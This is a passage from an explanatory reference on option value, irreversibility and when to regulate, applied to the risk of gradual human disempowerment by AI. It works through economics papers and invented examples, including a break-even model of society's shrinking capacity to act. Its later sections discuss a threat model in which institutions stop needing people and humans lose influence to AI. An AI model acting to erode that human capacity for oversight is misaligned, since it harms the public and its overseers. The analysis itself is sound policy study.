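With γ = 2, the two effects conflict. If people can remove the stock, consumption today rises from about 3 to about 4 over the same range of research quality. If they cannot, consumption today falls over part of the range and rises over another part.

Nobody knows which side of the boundary real societies are on. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100. In *Optimal prevention of unknown risks*, Gollier (2002) describes a value above 1 as widely accepted. With such a value, the prospect of scientific progress favours more exposure now, unless irreversibility outweighs this effect.

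That later paper also shows that the answer depends on where the evidence comes from. In its model, people learn about a danger by suffering losses from it, and the condition is reversed, so uncertainty about the danger raises early prevention if P is less than 2A. A loss makes people poorer and also leads them to expect more losses. If A is large enough relative to P, this bad news makes money more valuable to them just when they have less of it, so preventing the first loss is worth more. The same society could therefore have reason to take fewer precautions now if it expects to learn from laboratory research, but more if it expects to learn from accidents.

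Gollier and Treich, two members of the original team, later accepted in *Option Value and Precaution* (2012) that the irreversibility effect supports the intuition behind the precautionary principle. But they found that it gives precaution a "weak economic basis" because other effects can offset it.

### Does the effect hold more widely?

Fisher and Hanemann, who had defended quasi-option value in the 1980s, thought that this literature had become too pessimistic. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, proposed a broader definition. Let â be the first-period choice that leaves the most flexibility. The effect holds if

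|a with better information − â| ≤ |a with worse information − â|,

in other words, if better information never moves the decision further from the most flexible choice.

Narain and colleagues applied this to a firm in Epstein's paper that must order machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers after it has learned more. Better information leads the firm to order fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, and more if they cannot. They measure flexibility by the range of output that the firm could still produce. On that measure, a small stock of machines is the flexible choice in the first case and a large stock in the second, so better information moves the firm towards flexibility in both. The larger order is therefore an instance of the effect, although it had looked like an exception.

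Narain and colleagues also argue that the conditions of Freixas and Laffont and of Gollier and colleagues are sufficient but not necessary. They changed one of the benefit functions in Freixas and Laffont's example and produced a case that still has more than one peak but in which the effect holds. Their disagreement with Gollier and colleagues is smaller than it appears, because Gollier and colleagues asked what would guarantee more caution for every risk and every improvement in information, while Narain and colleagues point out that the effect can hold in a particular case without that guarantee.

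They accept one important exception, which also appears in the published version, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2007). The effect can fail when people are unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another. In standard utility functions, a single parameter governs both this unwillingness and risk aversion. Narain and colleagues separated the two in simulations of a savings problem and found that the unwillingness to trade between periods caused the failures, even when risk aversion was low.

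A drawback of the broader definition is that analysts must decide what counts as flexibility in each problem before they can use the effect to predict anything. For the firm, the range of output is a reasonable measure, but a different measure could give a different answer.

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, avoid choosing a measure. They replace Epstein's condition, which requires the analyst to solve the second-period problem first, with one that applies directly to the payoffs. Their theorem covers all the standard models, including the pollution and toxic-good models above, but it limits the cases in which the irreversibility effect is guaranteed to hold. For most payoff functions, whether better information calls for more or less caution today depends on the exact beliefs and evidence. Only special classes, such as payoffs that are linear in the unknown, give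 a definite answer.

Salanié and Treich also suggest a different intuition, that better information favours first steps that make later mistakes more harmful, because someone who expects to be well informed expects to make fewer of them. Such steps look less flexible. In the pollution example, higher emissions now increase the harm from misjudging next year's emissions, but a country that will know θ is less likely to misjudge them.

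Salanié and Treich also found that the original effect is fragile. Arrow and Fisher treated clearing as irreversible, which amounts to an infinite cost of reversing it. In a forest model, Salanié and Treich replaced this infinite cost with one that increases smoothly. Whether learning then favours preservation depends on fine details of how the cost increases. If it is quadratic, so that each further hectare costs a fixed amount more than the last, learning has no effect on how much to clear today.

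Under the theorem, the effect still holds where the limit is real. If a cleared forest never grows back and clearing it today changes nothing else about the future, expecting better information favours preservation. But an analyst has to establish both conditions in each case.

### Which kind of harm is AI disempowerment?

The minister's inspection software could do both kinds of harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software has a 30% chance of being bad, and that bad software leaves hidden faults in every factory it inspects. Sending a human inspector to find and repair them costs €1 million per factory and saves €2 million if the software is bad. If the minister will never learn whether it is bad, the repairs are not worthwhile, because their expected saving of €0.6 million is less than their cost. If the minister will find out, the ministry can send inspectors only if the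 software is bad, for an average gain of €0.3 million per factory.

The information is then worth €6 million if the software has covered 20 factories and €24 million if it has covered 80. As with the pollutant, the prospect of learning favours wider use now. But if the last human inspectors leave when the software covers 80 factories, nobody can carry out the repairs and the information is worth nothing. The prospect of learning then favours stopping at 20, as it favours keeping the forest.

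Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, seems to combine the two cases. Losses in one area spread to others, so the harm resembles an accumulating pollutant while a society can still reverse it by giving something up. Only the irreversible end state in their argument resembles the cleared forest. Invoking the irreversibility effect therefore requires showing that using AI today removes responses that people would want later. Showing that the harm grows with use is not enough, although it may justify limits on other grounds.

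How abruptly those responses disappear also matters. The cost of refilling posts after a round of cuts seems to rise gradually with the number cut, while lost expertise is closer to impossible to rebuild.

Expecting new studies also gives ministers no reason to hold back today if they would keep replacing inspectors whatever the studies found, for instance because of budget pressure. Evidence from failures may be harder to ignore than evidence from research, but it comes only after people have suffered some of the harm. In Gollier's model of learning from losses, this early harm can strengthen the case for early prevention even where nothing is irreversible.

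## Why can option value argue for waiting to regulate?

People do not get back what they spent or gave up to comply with an AI law when it is repealed, so the same calculation that favours keeping the forest can also favour waiting to regulate.

### When the law is the irreversible step

Pindyck (1998) writes in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that environmental rules impose sunk costs in two forms. Power stations may have to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from their smoke, or pay more every year for low-sulphur coal. The yearly payments are sunk only to the extent that the policy commits the stations to keep making them.

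A law on inspection software would have both kinds of cost. Developers might have to rebuild the software so that an inspector can check each decision, and the ministry might have to employ those inspectors for years. Some companies would drop their products. Even if the government managed to repeal the law, those products might not come back, because the engineers would have moved on to other work.

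Suppose, again with invented figures, that the law costs €60 million, all of it sunk, and that the software has a 40% chance of being bad. Bad software would cause €50 million of harm in the next five years and €200 million after that. The law prevents all harm from the day it takes effect. In five years the minister will know whether the software is bad.

Without discounting, passing the law now is worth 0.4 × 250 − 60, or €40 million. Waiting five years and passing it only if the software is bad is worth 0.4 × (200 − 60), or €56 million. The minister should therefore wait, even though passing the law now would be better than never passing it.

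The difference comes from two sunk costs. Waiting gives the minister a 60% chance of avoiding a needless €60 million law, an expected saving of €36 million, and a 40% chance of allowing €50 million of harm, an expected cost of €20 million. Waiting is better here because the expected saving is larger than the expected cost. If bad software would instead cause €120 million of harm in the first five years, the expected cost of waiting would be €48 million, and the minister should pass the law now.

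### The bad-news principle

If the harm after year five were €2 billion instead of €200 million, passing the law now would be worth €760 million and waiting would be worth €776 million. Waiting would still be better by the same €16 million. The size of the later harm doesn't affect whether to wait, because a law passed in year five would prevent that harm just as well as one passed now.

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, found this pattern in business investment while trying to explain why investment rises and falls so sharply over the business cycle (*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, 1983). Under a rule in an earlier version of the paper, an irreversible project is worth starting now only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that news will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. For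 the minister, delay costs €20 million, which is less than 0.6 × €60 million, or €36 million, so the rule favours waiting.

Economists call this rule the bad-news principle because it includes only bad news about the project. Maoz (2004) explains in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* that a firm that waits for good news before investing will earn the same profits afterwards as one that invested at once. Those profits cancel out when the firm compares the two plans, however large they are.

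When the decision is whether to pass a law, the bad news is that the harm it was meant to prevent turns out to be small. Small harm is otherwise good news, so Pindyck renamed the rule the "good news principle" when he applied it to pollution. The rule is counterintuitive because people who want early regulation usually point to how bad the worst case could be. A severe worst case is, on its own, a reason to have a law at some point. It is a reason to have one now only if some of the harm would come before a later law could take effect, or if the later law might not work.

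### Pindyck's two irreversibilities

In a 1998 paper, published in a journal in 2000, Pindyck weighed two kinds of irreversibility in environmental policy. A policy's sunk costs can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait, but preventing lasting damage is a "sunk benefit", which is a reason to act early.

Pindyck (2001) illustrated this in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* with a policy that would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a sunk cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment currently costs society $20 a year. In ten years that cost will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal odds. The pollutant decays by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Adopting the policy today has a net present value of $500 million.

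A government that acts today spends $2 billion, while one that waits has an even chance of spending that amount in ten years, an expected cost of $670 million in today's money. Acting now therefore costs an extra $1.33 billion and prevents an extra $1.243 billion of damage, so waiting is better by $87 million. The table shows what happens when Pindyck changes one assumption at a time, with amounts in billions of dollars.

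| Assumption changed | Extra cost of acting now | Extra benefit of acting now | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollutant decays by 1% a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 per ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| Repeal recovers 90% of the policy's cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |

Slower decay makes the damage last longer, which is enough to reverse the decision. Widening the range of future damage strengthens the case for waiting, even though it makes the worst case worse, because only the lower damage figure affects when to act. In the last row, the government can repeal the policy after ten years if the damage turns out to be low. Acting now is better if repeal would recover more than about three quarters of the cost.

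In the 1998 model, new information about the damage keeps arriving, and the damage per ton fluctuates by about 20% a year. With the same cost, decay and discount rate, the ordinary rule would be to adopt the policy once damage reached $16 a ton. Pindyck found that the government should wait until damage reached $32 a ton, or nearly $60 if the fluctuations were twice as large. *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* later corrected a version of the model in which damage rises with the square of the pollution, but confirmed the simpler version that produced these figures.

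In Pindyck's model, greater uncertainty always leads to more delay, largely because the model assumes that adopting the policy commits society to a permanent cut in emissions. Waiting commits it only to a little more pollution, since the government can reconsider at any time. Pindyck thought environmental laws often do involve such permanent commitments, but accepted that treating all their costs as sunk may be extreme.

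Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, assumed the opposite about a polluted lake. If a government controls the pollution and then learns that the lake was in no danger, it can allow the pollution again. If it does nothing and another species replaces the trout, the trout may never return, however clean the water becomes. In this case, expecting to learn more favours early control. The two papers use much the same theory but reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about which step a government can reverse.

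### What climate models found

Climate economists tried to work out which irreversibility matters more for greenhouse gases. Charles Kolstad began with a three-period model, which Pindyck's 1998 paper summarizes. The model assumes that gases stay in the atmosphere permanently and that society learns about the damage between the first and second periods. Faster learning lowers initial emissions if none of the cost of cutting them is sunk, but can raise or lower them if some of it is. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996), Kolstad describes a tension between emitting less today, to avoid lasting damage, and investing less in pollution control, to avoid buying equipment that proves useless.

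Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* then put both effects into a model of climate and economic growth with uncertain damage. The build-up of greenhouse gases did not significantly affect how learning changed today's policy, while sunk spending on controlling emissions had a small effect. The results also suggested that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one.

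The build-up matters so little because a limit on later choices affects today's decision only if a later government would want to go beyond it. A government that regrets past emissions can cut its own to zero, but it can't go further without a way to remove gases from the air. If even bad news would not make it want to go below zero, it loses nothing from this limit. Sunk spending on control is different because a government regrets it whenever the damage turns out to be lower than expected.

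Even when the limit matters, learning can favour more emissions now. In the two-year pollution example, suppose the pollutant's damage figure, θ, is equally likely to be 0 or 4, instead of 0 or 2. A country that will not learn θ should emit 0.20 units this year. A country that will learn θ and could remove pollution next year should emit 0.43 units now and remove 0.14 if the pollutant proves harmful. A country that will learn θ but cannot remove pollution should emit 0.33 units now. Irreversibility makes this last country more careful, but it still emits more than the country that will not learn θ.

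In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so they could not use the general theory to determine whether expecting to learn more should make climate policy stricter or looser. They therefore added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model of warming. They found that, for most parameter values, a government that expects better information should cut emissions less today than one that does not.

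In these early models, damage rises smoothly with the amount of gas. Later models include tipping points, so emissions raise the chance of a catastrophe. That risk increases the best amount to spend early on control, regardless of how much of that spending can be recovered. The models differ on whether unrecoverable spending or accumulated gas affects the decision more.

In Pindyck's example, waiting was better than acting now by only $87 million. If another ten years of emissions brought a 1% chance of crossing a threshold, acting now would be better as long as the resulting loss had a present value of more than $8.7 billion.

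### The argument applied to AI

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank that generally favours free markets, argues for waiting on AI laws. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) says that a regulator holds a "regulatory real option", meaning that it can act now or keep its authority in reserve until it knows more. Rinehart argues that a growing gap between technology and law, a common complaint about AI, is often a reason to wait, because a government that hurries to close the gap may regulate the wrong thing.

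Rinehart points out that AI is already subject to rules, counting more than 500 regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level that bear on it. The essay adds that agencies can recall products and protect consumers. If agencies can use those powers to deal with most early harms, waiting does less harm. Rinehart acknowledges that waiting is hard on companies, which have to plan without knowing the rules and often lobby for clear ones, but thinks badly designed state laws could leave everyone worse off than the uncertainty does.

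The essay gives a reason to wait, but it contains no probabilities or costs, so it doesn't show that this reason outweighs the harm of waiting. One way to check is break-even analysis, which calculates how likely a harm must be for a rule to be worth its cost. It is one of the methods suggested in the Harvard Kennedy School paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Gibson and Tang, 2025). In the original version of the minister's example, the law is better than never regulating if the chance of bad software is above 24%, but better than waiting only if the chance is above about 55%. Between those figures, an ordinary break-even test would support a law that the minister should postpone.

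Gibson and Tang also draw on option theory, but they are more cautious about AI than Rinehart. They treat regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. A government can therefore begin with a limited rule, watch what happens and change course. Because AI might cause what they call "near-existential" harm, they think policymakers should err on the side of caution when designing the rules and be willing to reconsider their decisions as evidence arrives.

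Their approach works best if abandoning a rule saves most of its cost. In Pindyck's example, it had to save about three quarters. A rule that makes a ministry pay for a second opinion on each serious case could meet that threshold, because the payments stop when the rule ends. A rule that makes developers rebuild their software probably could not. An expiry date would make either rule easier to end, but the developers would not recover what they had already spent.

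### Which AI rules can wait?

Rinehart's case for waiting assumes that a law passed later will work as well as a law passed now. That assumption is also why €2 billion of later harm made no difference to the minister's timing. If the later law might fail, for instance because the inspectors who would enforce it have left, the later harm does affect the timing, in proportion to the chance of failure. Rinehart writes that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention, but detecting a danger helps only people who can still respond to it.

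The case for waiting also assumes that little harm happens in the meantime. Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, gives the example of the ozone layer. Governments knew by 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, but they did not sign the Montreal Protocol, the treaty restricting the chemicals responsible, until 1987. Treich accepts that in 1974 a catastrophe looked unlikely and that cutting emissions would surely have cost more than its expected benefit, but objects that this reasoning ignored irreversibility and the prospect of learning more. Governments were still able to restrict the chemicals 13 years later, but they could not take back what industry had already released.

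People also make investments while a government waits. *To Build or Not to Build?*, a paper on climate policy, treats investment in polluting equipment as irreversible too, and shows that a rising carbon tax discourages companies from buying it. If a government says nothing about AI for five years, ministries will sign contracts for AI software and reorganize their offices around it. A later law would make part of that spending worthless, so the people who approved the spending would have a reason to oppose the law.

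Both assumptions are reasonable for many AI rules. A government can start requiring labels on AI-written letters in 2031 about as easily as in 2026, and unlabelled letters do limited harm until then. The same is true of an accuracy standard for software whose mistakes are soon noticed, provided that people can still correct them. When harms can be discovered only through use, early restrictions may prevent the learning that would make a later rule better. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that such learning generally favours faster adoption.

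In another model, where two technologies compete, Gans finds that rules applied after harm has occurred, especially legal liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. The best approach depends heavily on the size of the potential harm relative to the benefits. Liability suits a case like a faulty inspection that makes 50 people ill, because a court can identify the victims and order compensation. It works much less well for a gradual loss of expertise across a whole government, since no single decision causes the loss and money would not quickly replace the experts.

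Other rules lose their effect if they come late. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, a later ban cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Limits on political spending by AI companies may also become harder to pass if Kulveit and colleagues are right that firms will use their profits from automation to shape policy. Governments also need time to build the authority and staff to regulate, and Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that a government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late.

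The minister may therefore need to divide the law into parts. The minister can wait for the evidence in year five before setting the accuracy standard, as long as there are still inspectors who can check the software against it. Training inspectors takes years, so the minister has to decide now to keep recruiting them.

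## What changes if the ability to act later is shrinking?

For the minister deciding on a law about inspection software, waiting five years was worth €16 million more than passing the law at once, if the later law was certain to work. Suppose it would work with probability q, and the government would pay for it whether or not it worked. With €200 million of later harm, waiting is then worth 0.4 × (200q − 60) million euros, which is more than the €40 million from acting now only if q is above 80%. With €2 billion of later harm, q would have to be above 98% for waiting to be better.

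This q, the retention probability, is the probability that an intervention would still work if a society postponed it until more is known. The model below isolates the effect of q. It is an illustration made for this reference, with invented numbers.

### The break-even retention probability

Suppose a society faces a possible threat, which is real with probability p. If the threat is real and nobody stops it, it causes a loss of L. Intervening costs c, now or later. Intervening now always works. If the society waits, it finds out whether the threat is real and intervenes only if it is, but the intervention then works only with probability q.

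Acting now costs c. Waiting costs nothing if the threat is not real. If it is real, the society pays c and still has a 1 − q chance of suffering the loss, so the expected cost of waiting is

p[c + (1 − q)L].

The two courses cost the same when

(1 − q)pL = (1 − p)c.

The left side is the expected loss from intervening too late, and the right side is the expected saving from not intervening needlessly. Solving for q gives the break-even retention probability:

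q = 1 − c(1 − p)/(pL).

Below this value, acting now is better.

Suppose the threat has a 10% chance of being real and would cost 100, while the intervention costs 4. If the capacity to act is certain to last, waiting costs 0.4 on average. If the capacity has a 50% chance of lasting, waiting costs 5.4. The break-even value of q, the probability that the capacity lasts, is 0.64, so the society should wait unless it has more than a 36% chance of losing the capacity. A shortcut to the 36% is to multiply the odds against the threat (9 to 1) by the intervention's cost as a share of the loss (4%).

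The break-even q depends heavily on p, the chance that the threat is real. It is 0.24 if p is 5% and 0.84 if p is 20%. Two people who agree that q is 0.5 could therefore disagree about whether to act now only because one puts p at 5% and the other at 20%.

At p = 0.02, waiting is always better. The expected loss is only 2, so paying 4 to prevent it would be a mistake even if this were the last chance. A shrinking capacity to act can justify taking a worthwhile step sooner, but it can't make a step with a negative net present value worthwhile. In this example, the net present value is positive only if p is above 0.04.

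The break-even q also depends on the size of the loss, rising from 0.64 to 0.964 if L is 1,000 instead of 100. For a large enough loss, almost any decline in capacity favours acting now, even against an unlikely threat, so the answer can depend on a guess about the worst case.

The relevant q is the probability that the capacity to act will last if the threat is real. Suppose the capacity is certain to last if AI does not threaten human influence, but has a 50% chance of lasting if it does. If the chance of a real threat is 10%, the capacity has a 95% chance of lasting overall. But a society needs the capacity only if the threat is real, so q is 0.5, which is low enough to favour acting now. This distinction matters for gradual disempowerment because the same process would cause both the harm and the loss of capacity.

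Uncertainty about q itself is easier to handle. The expected loss from waiting falls linearly as q rises, so only the average value of q matters. A government that finds 0.9 and 0.3 equally plausible can use 0.6. For the same reason, q can represent the share of the loss that a late intervention would prevent, rather than the chance of preventing all of it.

### What happens to quasi-option value

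In the example, the value of learning stays the same over most of the decline in the capacity to act. Under Traeger's rule, the society should act now only if the net present value of doing so, here 10 − 4 = 6, exceeds the sum of quasi-option value and simple option value.

If the society postpones an intervention and learns nothing, the intervention's simple option value is 10q − 4, or zero if that is negative, because the society would then drop it. If the society postpones the intervention until it knows the truth, the intervention is worth 0.1 × (100q − 4), or 10q − 0.4. Quasi-option value is the difference between these two values.

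| Retention probability (q) | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Sum | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.6 | 9.6 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.6 | 7.6 | Wait |
| 0.64 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6 | Either |
| 0.4 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | Act now |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Act now |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Act now |

When q is at least 0.4, learning is worth 3.6 because it has a 90% chance of saving the society from spending 4 needlessly. That saving does not depend on whether the intervention would have worked. Below 0.4, a society that learned nothing would not intervene later, so learning helps by revealing when a late attempt is still worth making. This benefit shrinks as q falls and reaches zero at 0.04. At that point, even if the society knew the threat was real, a 4% chance of preventing a loss of 100 would be worth only the 4 that the intervention costs.

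The decline in capacity reduces the simple option value first, so between 0.64 and 0.4 learning keeps its full value but waiting is still the wrong choice. An advocate of waiting can therefore be right about how useful new evidence would be without having shown that a government should wait for it.

### When the evidence is imperfect

So far, waiting has always revealed the truth. Suppose instead that the society detects a real threat only 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it hears nothing, the chance that the threat is real drops from 10% to about 2%, so it does not intervene, and it sometimes suffers the loss as a result. The expected cost of waiting becomes

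p[0.8c + (1 − 0.8q)L],

and the break-even q rises from 0.64 to 0.79. If the monitoring also raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, some needless interventions return and the break-even reaches 0.835.

If monitoring detects fewer than 62.5% of real threats, the absence of a warning is not reassuring enough to justify inaction. The society would intervene whether or not it received a warning, so waiting has no benefit, even if the capacity to act is certain to last.

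### How long the capacity has to last

A government is more likely to have a view on how many years it has than on q. Suppose decisive evidence arrives at a constant rate λ and the capacity to act disappears at a constant rate δ, independently of each other. At any moment, the two events have chances in the ratio λ to δ of happening next, so the probability that the evidence comes first is

q = λ/(λ + δ).

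If the evidence will take five years on average, λ is 0.2 a year. For q to reach 0.64, δ can be at most 0.1125 a year, so the capacity must have an expected life of at least 8.9 years. If the chance that the threat is real were 20%, the capacity would need an expected life of about 26 years, and if it were 5%, only 1.6 years. If the evidence detects only 80% of real threats, the required life rises from 8.9 years to nearly 19.

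These figures allow for the possibility that the evidence arrives early. If a study will report in exactly five years, the capacity needs an expected life of 11.2 years. Governments also need time to respond. If the evidence again arrives at random after five years on average, but the capacity must then survive another two years while governments pass and carry out a measure, the required life is about 14 years. The evidence on how long the capacity to resist AI disempowerment will last is much less precise than these numbers.

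*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) considers a firm that can pay a fixed cost at any time for a project whose value fluctuates. The opportunity may become worthless at some unknown date, for example because a rival launches a better product. McDonald and Siegel found that this risk affects the decision in the same way as a higher discount rate, so a 3% yearly chance of losing the opportunity is equivalent to adding three percentage points to the discount rate.

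In one of their cases, with an interest rate of 2%, a risk-neutral firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Adding a 3% yearly risk of losing the opportunity lowers this threshold to 1.56 times the cost. With the 11.25% yearly risk from the example above, their formula gives about 1.3. The threshold always stays above 1 because news about the project arrives continuously in their model, so even a short wait may reveal that the project is not worth having. A shrinking capacity to act therefore weakens the case for waiting, but a positive net present value is still not enough to justify acting immediately.

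### What the model leaves out

The q model omits several things that could change the decision, and they do not all point the same way.

Discounting favours waiting if the loss is distant. If the loss of 100 would come in 20 years and the later intervention would take place in five, a 3% discount rate lowers the break-even q from 0.64 to about 0.34. Harm during the wait favours acting now. If a real threat would cause an extra loss of 10 before the evidence arrived, the break-even q would rise from 0.64 to 0.74.

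The model also assumes that acting now always works. If an early intervention has only a 90% chance of success, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to design it, the break-even falls to 0.54. The choice depends on how much effectiveness the society loses by waiting, and a late intervention may make up for some of the lost capacity with a better design.

Part of the cost of acting early may also be recoverable. If a government could recover half the cost after learning that the threat was not real, the break-even would rise to 0.82, because a needless intervention would waste less.

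The society could also carry out only part of the intervention now. Suppose the first 1 spent would prevent half the loss, and the remaining 3 would prevent the other half. The break-even q is then 0.82 for the cheap part and 0.46 for the expensive part. If q is between those values, the society should do the cheap part now and wait on the rest. It might also spend money on raising q, which is fixed in the model.

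Research on invasive species covers two of these omissions, harm during the wait and recoverable costs. *Bioeconomics of invasive species* (Sims, Finnoff and Shogren, 2016) studies five species using a model from *When is a "wait and see" approach to invasive species justified?* (Sims and Finnoff, 2013). In the model, a government can pay to slow an invader whose spread and damage are uncertain, and it chooses when to start and how strict to be.

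If the policy is completely irreversible, such as releasing a predator that nobody can recapture, the government should often wait. In the version without economic uncertainty, it should start controlling the Japanese beetle only when the insect has spread 350 kilometres, which takes nearly 40 years at its average speed of 9 kilometres a year. The cereal leaf beetle spreads by about 87 kilometres a year and would fill its potential range in about 20 years, so the government should act against it immediately.

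If the government can cancel the policy and recover some of its cost, as it might with a quarantine, it should start immediately against all five species. The best early policy is usually milder than the irreversible one. Against the bighead carp, it reduces the spread by about half as much. Sims and colleagues consider most control measures adjustable in this way, which makes "wait and see" hard to justify in practice.

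In the model, the government's ability to slow the invader doesn't decline. The government acts early against a fast invader because a late policy would have less territory left to protect. A government facing rapid adoption of AI might have the same reason to act early, even if its officials stayed as capable as they are now. A decline in their capability would be a further reason.

### If the loss of capacity is visible in advance

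In the q model, the capacity to act disappears without notice. Research on financial options suggests that this assumption matters a great deal. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the share pays no dividends, the owner should not buy before the option expires, because waiting delays the payment and protects the owner if the share price falls. Dividends are a reason to buy early, since only shareholders receive them. Similarly, the harm that an early intervention would prevent during the wait is a reason to act early.

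Broadie and Detemple (1995), in *American Capped Call Options on Dividend-Paying Assets*, added a cap, which limits what the owner can gain. Once the share price reaches the cap, the owner has no further gain to wait for. But if the share pays no dividends and its price is still below the cap, the owner should wait, even if the cap is about to fall steeply. As long as the cap falls continuously, the owner can buy when the cap meets the share price.

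The same reasoning applies to a society that can see its capacity running out. Suppose an alarm always sounds just before the capacity disappears, in time to intervene. The society can then wait for evidence and intervene anyway if the alarm sounds first. The expected cost of this plan is c[1 − q(1 − p)], which is never more than c. With q at 0.5, the expected cost is 2.2, compared with 4 for acting now and 5.4 for waiting without an alarm.

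At the same q, waiting is better than acting now if the alarm gives enough notice in at least 44% of the cases where the capacity would otherwise disappear first. So someone who wants to act immediately because capacity is falling has to argue both that it is falling fast and that people would not notice in time.

### Reaction time and time left

Noticing in time depends on how long a response takes. In a widely read article on climate change, Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, proposed a measure of emergency that includes this delay. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system changes abruptly and often irreversibly. Their formula is

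E = p × D × τ/T,

where p is the probability of the bad outcome, D is the damage, τ is the time needed to react and T is the time left in which to intervene. If τ/T is greater than 1, they write, "we have lost control". They argue that the time left to prevent climate tipping could already be close to zero, while reaching net zero emissions would take at least 30 years. Even then, people might still control how fast the damage builds up.

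The ratio is useful for distinguishing threats that are merely slow from those that are safe to wait on. A government that plans to learn before acting has to compare the time left with the combined time for learning and reacting. If it needs four years to rebuild an inspectorate and has eight years left, the ratio is one half, but spending the first five years gathering evidence would leave only three years for the rebuilding.

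The formula has two gaps as a guide to decisions. It leaves out the cost of acting, so it cannot show when a needless intervention would be worse than the risk. E also keeps rising as T approaches zero, even though an intervention that can no longer succeed is not worth paying for. Lenton and colleagues would probably reject the first objection because they doubt that any cost-benefit analysis can help with a possible threat to civilization.

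Sunk costs can also delay a response until it is too late. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, examined this possibility for Asian carp, which have spread north through the Mississippi towards the Great Lakes. The conventional view is that nobody could eradicate the carp once they were established there. The damage becomes irreversible at one threshold, and control becomes worth its sunk cost at another. If the invasion reaches the first threshold before the second, irreversible damage is inevitable. The q model accounts for this danger by including the chance of being too late in the cost of waiting.

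### Whether warnings come early enough

*From trends to optimized forecasts* (du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) divides the reaction time into a delay for deciding and a delay for carrying out the decision. To prevent tipping, a government normally needs more warning time than the two delays combined. If passing a law would take two years and training the inspectors three, a warning four years ahead would be too late. Some systems allow a "safe overshoot", crossing the threshold but recovering if people reverse the pressure quickly enough. Where prevention fails, a government can still adapt, but it has to spend the money in advance, and that money is wasted if the warning was false.

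They also argue that a warning must have a time limit. Nobody can test a prediction that a system will tip at some unspecified date, or compare it with the time needed to react. The same applies to a claim that humans will eventually be unable to regain their influence.

The usual way to warn of tipping in a natural system is to look for slower recovery from small shocks, which often precedes it. This method is appealing because it needs no detailed model of the system, but *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* notes that managers have yet to apply such signals directly. The paper models a warning system that sends an alert when an indicator passes a chosen trigger value. A lower trigger gives more notice but usually causes more false alarms.

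*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) examined whether warning signals help predict the collapse of honey bee colonies. It confirmed that standard models of a colony predict the expected signals before collapse. The signals were also detectable in temperature records from real hives, but they did little to distinguish the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, but was still only a modest guide. Comparable signals for societies would be harder to find and test, because beekeepers can measure a hive's temperature many times a day and have seen many colonies collapse, whereas nobody has seen a modern society lose its influence to AI.

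Warnings may be shortest when one system drives another. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) models a slow system whose tipping pushes a faster one past its own threshold. Pressure on the slow system may build very gradually, but warnings for the faster system typically appear only over a period about as long as the slow one takes to tip. If the losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe spread from the economy to the state in this way, officials could see decades of gradual change in employment but have only a few years' notice that they were about to lose their capacity to act.

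## Is society losing its ability to act against AI disempowerment?

Whether a government can safely wait for evidence about AI depends on how long it will still be able to act on that evidence. Nobody has measured this. The main reason to expect this ability to decline is an argument about incentives, which one researcher has turned into a simulation. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

### Why institutions might stop needing people

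Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people deliberately keep them that way, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because institutions depend on people's work. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit considers this dependence most of the reason institutions serve people at all.

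In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore mostly make things for people who earn their money by working. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink. Workers would lose the power to strike, and consumers would lose much of their influence over what companies produce.

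Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this pressure helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who can stand aside during a revolt. A state that ran its administration and security forces with AI, and funded itself with taxes from AI companies, would have less to fear from its citizens. But this dependence on citizens may matter less once people have rights. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one while earning a great deal from it.

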